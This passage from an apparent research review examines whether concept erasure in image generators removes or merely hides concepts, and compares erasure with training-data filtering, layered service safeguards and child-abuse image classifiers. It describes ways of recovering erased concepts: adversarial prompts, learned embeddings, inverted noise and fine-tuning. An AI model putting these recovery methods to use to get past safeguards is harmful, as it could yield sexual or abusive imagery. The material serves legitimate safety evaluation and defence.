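A model that has lost a concept might still reproduce such a picture from some very strange noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore also asked whether the starting noise was likely, meaning whether it resembled the random noise from which the model normally starts. That noise consists of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its negative log-likelihood is

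−log p(z) = (k/2) log 2π + ½ Σ z_i²

where z is the noise and k is 16,384. For random noise the result is about 23,300, with a standard deviation of only about 91, so nearly every draw falls between 23,000 and 23,600. Noise far outside this range is unlike anything the model received in training.

The raw scores are hard to interpret, so the team measured the distance between the scores of the erased concept's pictures and those of random noise, then divided it by the same distance for ordinary photographs. The ratio should be large if erasure has worked, and is about 1 if the erased concept's pictures are no further from noise than ordinary photographs are. In the paper's invented example of successful forgetting, the ratio is 43.

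The highest ratio for any real edit was 2.49, for ESD applied to parachutes. Most edited models scored about the same as the unedited one. In an earlier version of the paper, the ratio for nudity was 1.45 after ESD, 1.37 after UCE, and 1.37 with no edit. A detector found nudity in every reconstruction from every model. The typical error in these reconstructions was about 2% of the full brightness range, with or without an edit.

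If each picture had only one such starting point, a developer could perhaps find it and train the model to draw something else from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore looked for at least ten starting points for each of five pictures per concept, beginning every search from a different, unrelated photograph. The searches found starting points that were far apart but produced nearly the same picture. Their average distance was between about 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. Blocking starting points one at a time would therefore not work, and the researchers suggest that complete erasure may be intractable. Some of this variety probably comes from the autoencoder, though, since the searches rely on many different compressed pictures decoding to almost the same image.

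The results are striking, but the formula for how "likely" a noise vector is depends only on the sum of its squared values, which measures its overall size. A vector of ordinary size can still contain a pattern that would practically never arise by chance. It also has as many numbers as the compressed picture, enough to carry the whole picture into the model. The audit shows that some noise can still make the model produce the concept, but not that a user would ever come across such noise.

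The team also didn't test a model that had never learned the concepts. They count a picture as remembered if the model can generate it, whether through training on it or through general skill, and by that standard a model with no churches in its training data might "remember" a church. They ran a partial check with the shuffled picture of a church mentioned earlier. Its starting noise was less likely (23,890, against 23,050 for the intact church), and the reconstruction was poor. The procedure therefore doesn't reproduce everything equally well, but a shuffled picture is much stranger than an unfamiliar building.

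### Learned embeddings and inverted noise

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared several ways of bringing back erased concepts on the same models. They applied the erasure methods ESD, UCE and Receler to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler adds small modules to the network and trains them against adversarial prompts, which a program has optimised to bring the concept back. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, with 150 test pictures for each. They used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the share of generated pictures that contain the erased concept.

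The benchmark uses three kinds of input: ordinary or adversarial text, embeddings learned by fitting them to a reference picture, and inverted latents. An inverted latent is the starting noise found by running the generation process backwards from a reference picture, much as in the audit by Rusanovsky and colleagues. The testers compute the embedding or noise on the edited model if they have full access to it; with restricted access, they compute it on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then use it on the edited model.

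| Input | Access | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | Prompts only | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | Prompts only | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Full | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding | Restricted | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, reference picture slightly altered | Restricted | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Inverted noise, no prompt | Full | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
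| Inverted noise, no prompt | Restricted | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted noise, prompt naming the concept | Full | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Inverted noise, prompt naming the concept | Restricted | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

The unedited model drew the named object in 96.1% of pictures, so all three methods work fairly well against ordinary prompts. But in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), edited models still drew the concept cleanly in 21% of 15,600 test cases, even without any attempt to recover it.

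The learned embeddings are the best evidence in the table that ESD and UCE hide concepts. With full access, embeddings brought the rate for both methods back to over 90%, close to that of the unedited model. An embedding is far too small to hold a detailed picture, so most of what the model draws in response must come from its parameters.

The inverted noise gives higher rates but weaker evidence, because it can carry so much of the reference picture. Weng and colleagues note that it inherently preserves information about the concept. The effect of the prompt is more revealing. With full access, the model edited with ESD reproduced the concept in 92.9% of pictures when there was no prompt, but in only 57.5% when the prompt named the concept. This is what one would expect if the edit steers the model away from the concept whenever its name appears.

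Restricted access lowers most of the rates, but the testers still need the unedited model, which the owner of a closed model would keep private. They also need a way to feed embeddings or noise into the edited model, which a text-only service doesn't offer. The two models don't have to match exactly. When Weng and colleagues computed the noise on Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4 and gave no prompt, the rates were 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler.

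The team also proposes a defence that uses attention maps partway through generation to find the region where the concept is forming, then replaces that region with fresh noise. With full access and no prompt, this reduced the rates for inverted noise to between 35% and 54%. But it is an outer safeguard, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

### A few minutes of further training

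In *Erased or Dormant?* (2025), Liu and Zhang describe an erasure method as one that is meant to make the probability of a concept zero for a limited set of prompts. They conclude that the method has not really removed the concept if a different prompt and a small change to the parameters then make that probability positive.

This standard is too strict if taken literally. A generator that starts from random noise may give almost any picture some tiny probability, so even a model that never learned the concept could fail. A better test is how little training the edited model needs to produce the concept again.

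Liu and Zhang tested ESD and UCE on ten objects and five painters' styles, using two kinds of fine-tuning. DreamBooth, a common way of personalising a model, trains the edited model on a few pictures of the erased concept. The other method reverses ESD's training so that the model moves towards the concept. Both methods need full access to the model's parameters. The figures below are a classifier's average accuracy on the ten objects.

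| Method | Before erasure | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Reversing the edit on one consumer graphics card took only about four minutes with DreamBooth and about six with reversed ESD. These times are for one object, the cassette player, which the classifier recognised in only 6.75% of the unedited model's pictures.

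DreamBooth's results are difficult to interpret because the method supplies pictures of the concept. The scores for painting styles suggest that it taught the models something new. ESD lowered the average style score from 0.219 to 0.093, and DreamBooth then raised it to 0.666, three times the unedited model's score. A test that only uncovered what the edit left behind should not raise the score so far above its starting point. DreamBooth could also lower a score, as it did for golf balls, from 68.5% after UCE to 15% after the extra training.

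Reversed ESD brought the same style score back to 0.217, almost exactly the original value. This looks much more like recovery, but how strongly it supports hiding depends on where the training signal comes from. The paper describes the signal as coming from within the erased model, but its notation could also mean that the original model supplies it. The result is strong evidence of hiding if the signal comes from the erased model, because the test then adds very little information, but if it comes from the original model, the test is closer to teaching the concept again.

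### Training on something else

Fine-tuning on pictures of other things avoids this difficulty, because the model sees no new pictures of the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each edited model on other pictures of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they fine-tuned on pictures of different celebrities. They did not choose these pictures to undo the edit. The table gives the share of test pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, for five of the seven methods.

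| Method | Celebrities: before → after fine-tuning | Cars, ships and birds: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

This is probably the strongest evidence for the view that editing hides concepts. A model could hardly learn the faces of 100 particular people from photographs of others, so ESD's edit must have left intact most of what the model needed to draw them. The result also means that a user could undo an edit by accident. Some fine-tuned models even drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as a car instead of an airplane.

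Suriyakumar and colleagues use a simplified, linear model of image generation to explain why fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept. Erasure moves the parameters in certain directions, and fine-tuning moves them again. If the two sets of directions overlap at all, some of the concept returns.

Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures hardly changed UCE's results, even though learned embeddings brought its erased objects back in 90.4% of pictures in *M-ErasureBench*. Such fine-tuning evidently tests how durable an edit is, and an edit can be durable even if it only redirects a name. UCE's resistance may also not hold everywhere. According to *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), George and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content in every method they examined.

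### The reply: stronger edits leave less

Researchers who develop erasure methods can answer that these audits mostly test early or weak edits, and that stronger edits resist more of the tests. The results for Receler partly support this. Adversarial prompts had no effect on it overall, and learned embeddings brought its erased concepts back in 56% of pictures, compared with about 90% for the other methods. But inverted noise worked as well against Receler as against the others.

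Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, offers a way to measure how much of a concept an edit leaves. While the edited model is drawing, a program adds a small correction at every step. It searches for the smallest total correction that ends in a picture two different classifiers recognise as the concept. This needs full access, and the classifiers supply the information about what the concept looks like. In theory, the smallest possible effort has an exact meaning:

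minimum effort = −log P(concept)

P(concept) is the probability that the edited model draws the concept with no correction. The minimum is 2.3 if the model does so in one picture out of ten, and 13.8 if it does so in one out of a million.

Zhu then generated 1,500 pictures from each edited model with prompts naming the concept, and counted how often it appeared using classifiers that were not used in the search. For nudity, UCE had an effort score of 3.9 and produced it in 16.4% of pictures. ESD scored 75.5 and produced it in 9.8%, and RECE scored 224.5 and produced it in 1.4%. Safe Latent Diffusion, which only steers the picture, scored close to zero and produced nudity in 85.5%, close to the unedited model's 88.2%. In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, whether an object or nudity, the method with the higher score produced it less often.

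The scores can't be read as probabilities. A true minimum of 224.5 would mean that nudity practically never appeared, yet RECE produced it about once in 70 pictures, so Zhu uses only the scores' ranking. A low score proves that the concept is easy to recover, but a high score may mean that the search missed an easy way to recover it. Some models with high scores still produced the concept when given prompts found by search. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all edits hide concepts equally.

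The same audit can also improve an edit. Zhu used the recovered pictures to identify further directions for UCE to remove, and the patched model produced nudity in none of 1,500 new pictures, down from 16.2%. For churches after RECE, a similar patch lowered the rate from 7.1% to 2.1%, while removing the same number of random directions raised the rate to 8.8%.

Other researchers have tried to make edits survive further training. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an edited model tends to bring certain attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, back towards their original state. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves 30 of these heads untouched and edits elsewhere. They erased guns and then fine-tuned the models with DreamBooth on four pictures of a dog. On the paper's basic measure, recovery rose from 2% to 24% for ESD, from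 0% to 6% for SHACE, and from 0% to 34% for SHACE without head protection.

It is less clear that the choice of heads matters. Protecting 30 random heads gave 4% on the same measure, slightly better than SHACE. SHACE's choice of heads helped mainly against adversarial prompts. After the dog training, these prompts brought guns back in 16% of attempts with SHACE and 42% with the random heads. *Erased but Recoverable* acknowledges that neither SHACE nor existing methods of this kind offer a general guarantee once someone trains the model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

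## The view that the concept must be kept out of the training data

Every erasure method starts with a model that has already learned the concept. Supporters of data filtering argue that developers should prevent the model from learning it at all. If the training data contain no pictures of a concept, they reason, the parameters hold nothing that a clever prompt could bring out. Users also can't switch off this protection as they can a safeguard added outside the model.

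*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, OpenAI's 2022 account of how it prepared the data for its second image generator, argues on practical grounds that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget is much harder. OpenAI therefore chose to remove some good pictures from the data rather than leave bad ones in.

In *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues apply the argument to open-weight models. If such a model never learned to draw sexual content, a user must first train it to do so, which takes pictures, computing time and some skill. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always succeed, so they claim only that filtering makes misuse of open-weight models harder. The case is stronger for a closed model whose owner offers no fine-tuning, because its users cannot add the missing ability.

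### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Before training it, OpenAI used classifiers to find and remove pictures of graphic violence and sexual content. To build a classifier, staff wrote down which pictures it should flag, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a first version on them.

OpenAI then improved the classifier through active learning, in which a program chooses pictures for people to label next. To reduce false alarms, the company set the classifier to flag almost anything that might be harmful and had people label what it flagged. Most of these pictures were harmless, so the labellers were mainly correcting mistakes. To find harmful pictures that the classifier overlooked, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled examples, and noted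 which harmful pictures they tended to miss. A program then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures, and people labelled those too.

The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset. OpenAI acknowledges that most of the removed pictures did not break its content policy. To check the filters' effect, the company trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it. OpenAI gives no rates, so the test does not show that filtering eliminated such content.

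Filtering also increased the model's bias towards men. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests two reasons why the filters would remove more pictures of women: web pictures may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. The imbalance also showed in the captions, where filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%.

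OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers drawn from each, and set

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

In OpenAI's example, half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs make up a third of the filtered set. A dog picture drawn from an equal mix of the filtered and unfiltered sets has a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered one, so its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture has about a 43% chance, so its weight is 0.75. Each dog picture therefore counts twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original balance.

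The classifier that sets the weights must not be too accurate. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's own rule, rate every surviving picture as equally typical of the original data, and give them all the same weight. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier that picked up only broad categories.

After reweighting, the drop for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a 1% rise. (The post swaps the two words in reporting these results, but its earlier figures make the order clear.) This is a good result, but the measure is rough because it counts words in captions, not people in generated pictures. Reweighting also can't bring back variety, since counting a dog picture twice doesn't add a different picture of a dog.

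For its next model, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This provided more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. But an early version of the model could still produce nudity, and OpenAI relied heavily on safeguards outside the model to block it.

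### A model that had never been shown people

OpenAI had already tried a far broader filter on GLIDE. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) wanted to openly release a small, 300-million-parameter version of the model but feared that people would use it for deepfakes. They collected several hundred million pictures from the web and removed those that contained people, violent objects or either of two hate symbols.

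To build the people filter, they labelled several thousand random pictures and trained a simple classifier on features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. They set it to miss fewer than 1% of the pictures with people in them. An early version overlooked people who were in poor light or partly hidden, and a CLIP model that captured finer detail fixed the cases they knew of. They found no missed people in a fresh batch of 1,024 pictures, but a batch of that size can't rule out people in about 0.3% of the pictures that got through, or roughly 900,000 in a set of 300 million.

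The filter worked well all the same. Nichol and colleagues tried to defeat it with adversarial prompts and never obtained a recognisable human being.

They then combined the filtered model with a public program that uses a CLIP model, trained on unfiltered data, to steer the picture towards the prompt. The combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. The same CLIP model did about as well when it steered a public model trained on ImageNet, so the filtered GLIDE added little to what people could already do. But the test shows that a component trained on unfiltered data can supply some of what the filter removed.

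The filtered model was also worse at drawing an orange triangle or a recycling symbol, which nobody had tried to remove. Nichol and colleagues attribute this to the smaller training set.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and its adjustable filter

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, used a narrower filter for version 2.0 in November 2022. LAION, the group that compiled the training data, also provided a classifier that scores from 0 to 1 how likely a picture is to be unsafe. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, Stability AI set the limit for version 2.0 at 0.1, which the card describes as conservative. At that limit, the filter could remove pictures that weren't clearly pornographic.

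The limit also removed many harmless pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset, so users had to work harder to generate good pictures of them. Within weeks, the company raised the limit to 0.98, which removes only pictures that the classifier rates as almost certainly unsafe, and trained the model further on the larger dataset to make version 2.1. Results for "Stable Diffusion 2" can therefore come from models trained with very different filters.

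Both versions could still draw nudity, as Gandikota and colleagues found for version 2.0. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), Wu, Shen and colleagues tested version 2.1 on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe pictures, generating ten pictures for each. A safety classifier flagged 14.4% of the pictures, compared with 20.9% for version 1.5. Openly sexual words produced fewer sexual pictures than before, but some art-related prompts still led to nude figures, including one that named only an artist known for surreal pencil drawings. A classifier looking for pornography probably gives many artistic nudes a fairly low score, so a limit of 0.98 would let nearly all of them through.

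Usage of the models also suggests that the filter had an effect, though a smaller one than the raw numbers imply. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a site where users share pictures and modified models, for three words associated with nudity. They got more than 179,000 results for Stable Diffusion 1.x and only 128 for 2.x. But people used version 2 much less overall. Based on the study's ratios, Civitai had only about 930 non-sexual modified models built on 2.x, against some 76,000 built on 1.x. The number of sexual models for each non-sexual one is a fairer comparison, and it was less than half as high for 2.x (0.20) as for 1.x (0.49). The filter may also explain part of the low overall use, since one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't produce sexual content.

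The next model, SDXL, is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found an even lower unsafe rate for it, 11.3%, and suspect that Stability AI had filtered its data too. Kamachee and colleagues suspect that it had not, because SDXL had the highest ratio of sexual to non-sexual models, 0.69. Stability AI has not disclosed how it treated such material in SDXL's training data, so neither result is good evidence about filtering.

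### Why one filter held and the other leaked

The two filters differed mainly in how much they removed. Nichol and colleagues removed all pictures of people, and with them nearly everything a model would need to draw a naked person. Stability AI removed pictures with a high score for explicitness but kept people, beach photographs and works of art. A model trained on these can still learn what bodies and bare skin look like and combine the two.

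Differences between the models probably also mattered. Small versions of GLIDE often failed to give objects the right properties or to combine unusual things, so the filtered model was poorly suited to reconstructing what the filter had removed. Its text encoder was also trained on the filtered data, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 used one that others had already trained. GLIDE's good record is based on its developers' own tests, while far more people have tried to generate sexual content with Stable Diffusion 2.

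A filter as broad as GLIDE's is rarely an option. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model that can't draw people is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. Most developers therefore need to find something narrower to remove.

### Recommendations, pledges and current practice

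The non-governmental organisations Thorn, which develops technology against child abuse, and All Tech Is Human recommend one such filter, which removes pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues explain that removing only abuse material is not enough, because a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content separately may be able to combine them. They report that OpenAI, Meta, Google and many other companies have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

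Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) sets out measures for developing, deploying and maintaining a model. For the development stage, Thorn asks companies to remove child sexual abuse material from their training data with specialised detection tools, to document their safety protocols and to test the model for child-safety failures. Thorn sells detection tools, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

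Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, used a similar argument when users protested against the filter in Stable Diffusion 2. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports his reply that no critic could explain why one model should contain both sexual content and images of children. A moderator of a community for sexual AI art objected that nobody restricts what a paintbrush can draw. Mostaque also pointed out that users could add sexual content by fine-tuning. That option addresses the artists' complaint, but it also means the filter would not stop a determined user.

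OpenAI still filters its training data. It told a US senator in a letter that it removes sexually explicit material during training and has signed Thorn's principles. The *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers OpenAI's video generator, describes filtering as an "additional layer of defense" alongside other safeguards, a more modest role than supporters of filtering give it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, refers to "rigorous filtering" of the training data.

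Developers of open-weight models, who can't rely on safeguards outside the model, often disclose very little about how they filter training data. Alibaba's Qwen team collected billions of captioned pictures for its image generator. The team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the filter for sexual, violent and other offensive material in a single sentence, with no threshold or error rate.

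Kamachee and colleagues found the same pattern in ten popular families of open-weight video generators. Only one technical report, for another Alibaba model called Wan, mentioned filtering out sexual content, and it did so in one sentence. They wrote to all ten developers, and one replied that it had used an unspecified filter. In searches for the ten families on Reddit, Wan accounted for 40% of the results in forums for sexual content but only 16% in general ones. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Wan's filter was not a strong safeguard. But users may also prefer Wan for its quality, or use versions that others have fine-tuned, so its popularity doesn't show how much the filter missed.

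### Limits that every filter faces

A developer first has to decide what counts as the concept. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children partly because "under 18" is a clearer line than "sexually explicit conduct". They still had to decide whether to include drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a body, and they included them all because a model might combine a shape learned from a sculpture with textures learned from photographs. Nichol and colleagues trained their hate-symbol classifier on only the swastika and the Confederate flag, and they expected symbols from other parts of the world to get through.

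Any automatic filter will also make mistakes, and in a very large dataset even a low error rate affects many pictures. Suppose that 1% of a billion pictures show the concept, and that a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 4% of the pictures without it. The filter would remove 9.9 million harmful pictures and 39.6 million harmless ones, and leave 100,000 harmful pictures in the dataset. About 5% of the dataset would be gone, four fifths of it by mistake. If the filter caught only 94% of the harmful pictures, the rate that Creţu and colleagues measured for the best of more than 20 ways of detecting children, 600,000 would remain. A stricter threshold would leave fewer harmful pictures but remove more harmless ones, as happened with the pictures of people missing from Stable Diffusion 2.0's training data.

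Checking every picture by hand would avoid many of these errors, but at one second per picture, a billion pictures would take one person about 140 years of full-time work. Difficult cases would take longer, and someone would have to look at all the abusive material. This is why OpenAI had people label only the pictures its classifiers could learn most from.

Mistakes in a filter are also expensive to correct. A developer who discovers after release that the filter missed something must either pay for another full training run or edit the finished model.

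## The view that hiding is enough when other safeguards surround the model

A company that runs its generator as a closed service can leave an unwanted ability in the model and control who can use it. On this view, the company doesn't have to prove that a concept is gone, as long as generating it takes more effort than users are willing to make and the company catches the people who keep trying.

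Closed services suit this strategy because their users can't run most of the recovery tests that defeat concept erasure. Learned embeddings, inverted noise and fine-tuning all require more access than a service gives when it accepts only text and pictures. Users can only use trial and error, and the company can record every attempt.

The company can also change its rules quickly. OpenAI uses a model called Safety Reasoner to check content against a written policy. It reports that updating the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier, and that it often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts the rules later. Nobody can adjust a training-data filter that way after a model's release. In some recent launches, though, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

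### The layers of a current service

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026, checks each request at several points. A language model first refuses requests that break policy. For those that pass, a second model examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, because a harmless-sounding instruction can be harmful when applied to a particular photograph. The same model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

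Uploaded pictures need their own check because they can supply what the prompt leaves out. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, point out that a model can still produce nudity from an unsafe reference picture after it has been edited to cut the link between the word and the image. As a picture forms, their safeguard compares each patch with stored examples of unwanted content and limits the information flowing to any patch that matches. On Flux models, its erasure rate was 91% for pictures generated from text and 77% for edits of existing pictures. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is also an outer safeguard.

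Developers can also train the system to respond to harmful requests with safe pictures. OpenAI did this with the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons about a request before drawing.

The last layer acts on the user's account. In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. Runway, which makes video generators, is stricter and promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to permanently ban users for any violation of its rule against sexual content involving children.

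### How much the layers catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for the model and the checks around it. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce pictures that break its policies, ran them through the model, and used an automated grader to judge the results. It then measured how many of the forbidden pictures each check would have stopped. The thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

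| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The 22.0% figure shows that the model can draw much of what OpenAI forbids. But the figure covers every policy category, including some that filtering the training data could hardly prevent.

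The two checks work better together than either does alone, but they tend to miss the same pictures. In standard mode, both missed 27 of the 685 forbidden pictures. If they failed independently, both would have missed about 20 (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%).

The thinking mode's training cut the share of forbidden pictures by more than two thirds, but the share that would have reached users hardly changed, because the checks missed 12.5% of the remaining pictures, up from 3.9% without the training. The training probably prevented pictures that the checks would have caught anyway. Adding a safeguard can therefore help much less than its own success rate suggests.

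OpenAI reports that Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, gave a safe picture 10.4% of the time on prompts designed to produce sexual pictures. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts, and an unsafe picture got through in 0.52%. For violence and gore, the model gave a safe picture 83.1% of the time and the safeguards blocked 16.3%. Protection against sexual pictures therefore depends mostly on blocking, which can also stop harmless requests.

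The 0.52% is a rough estimate. The percentages are consistent with one unsafe picture getting through in a test of only 193 sexual prompts, so the true rate for such prompts could be nearly 3%. ChatGPT Images 2.0 scored 2.07% on the same test, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often unsafe pictures were shown was statistically significant.

Even a low rate doesn't stop a user who can try hundreds of times, which is why account action matters. At 0.52%, a user would need about 190 attempts for each unsafe picture, and the service would block about 170 of them. Suppose the company closed an account after five blocked attempts. The chance of getting an unsafe picture before then would be

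1 − (0.891 / (0.891 + 0.0052))⁵ ≈ 2.9%

If the true rate of unsafe pictures were 3%, the chance would be about 15%. The formula assumes that users learn nothing from being blocked and don't open new accounts. OpenAI's tests didn't account for determined users who adapt, either, because they used a fixed set of prompts. In October 2026, security researchers got recent image models from OpenAI and Google to produce nudity despite their safeguards, according to *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

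### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

Services use additional tools to look for child sexual abuse images, including hash matching, which compares a picture with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes using it on uploads, together with a classifier made by Thorn. Services need classifiers as well because hash matching can't recognise new images, and nearly everything a generator produces is new.

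Developers can build a detector for child abuse images in two main ways. They can train it on real abuse images, which very few organisations may legally hold, or combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that the combined approach can miss abuse when the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit.

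OpenAI took the first route with a classifier it released on November 16, 2026. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material, helped OpenAI train and test it on restricted data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms had previously relied on a handful of classifiers whose makers published very little about them.

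OpenAI estimates that on pictures uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose the existing tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 of them were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 100 abusive ones, so reviewers would look at about 420 harmless pictures instead of 900. But the comparison doesn't show how many abusive pictures both tools miss.

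Newsroom America lists further results from companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first figure is the share of flags that were right, while the second is the share of abusive material that the classifier found.

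The most worrying result is that the classifier's main signal flagged only 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that, if the test images are representative, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, but nobody can check because those companies don't publish their figures.

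The card also discusses field-wide limits, such as the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. A person must still make a decision about each flagged picture. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives the classifier only to organisations that can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC.

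### Why the argument fails for downloaded models

None of these outside safeguards protects an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The user can delete the prompt check and the image check, and there is no account to close. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards for such models have to change the model itself in ways that are much harder to undo.

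Users can change the model too. They usually do this with LoRA, which produces a small file of added parameters called an adaptor. People can easily share adaptors and attach them to copies of the original model. Offenders have trained adaptors to produce abuse images of particular children. Civitai uses a form of concept erasure to prevent such images in its own online generator, but it relies on reports from users and outsiders to find harmful uploaded models.

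Reports to NCMEC of AI-generated abuse material rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, puts the 2025 number at more than 1.5 million. Changes in how companies detect and report such material can also affect these counts, so they don't directly measure how much of it exists.

Even harmless fine-tuning can bring an erased concept back, so an edit that survived it would help. SHACE, described earlier, withstood such fine-tuning better than ESD did, but it is not guaranteed to withstand training on the concept itself.

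Even complete removal wouldn't prevent someone from restoring a concept by fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues showed with painters' styles that fine-tuning can teach a model something it never learned. To prevent this, an edit would have to remove the concept and also make the model hard to retrain on it. Otherwise, a developer can only hope to make retraining more expensive.

### Auditing a model without making pictures

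Sites that host adaptors could remove the harmful ones if they could identify them. The usual test is to prompt a model and look at the images it generates. For child sexual abuse material, that test is illegal in the United States and several other places, whatever the tester's intention. Some earlier research avoided generating images but needed a few example images of the target concept, which are also illegal to possess.

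Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing that needs neither. A program attaches the adaptor to the original model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. As the network processes the noise, the program records the signals inside certain layers, but it never converts the result into a picture. It then averages the signals:

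Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ; ν_j)

Here Δ is the adaptor, ν_j is one of m noise samples, and H_t is the internal signal at step t of T. The average describes how the adaptor has changed the model's processing. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, uses it to label new adaptors as safe, adult or abusive.

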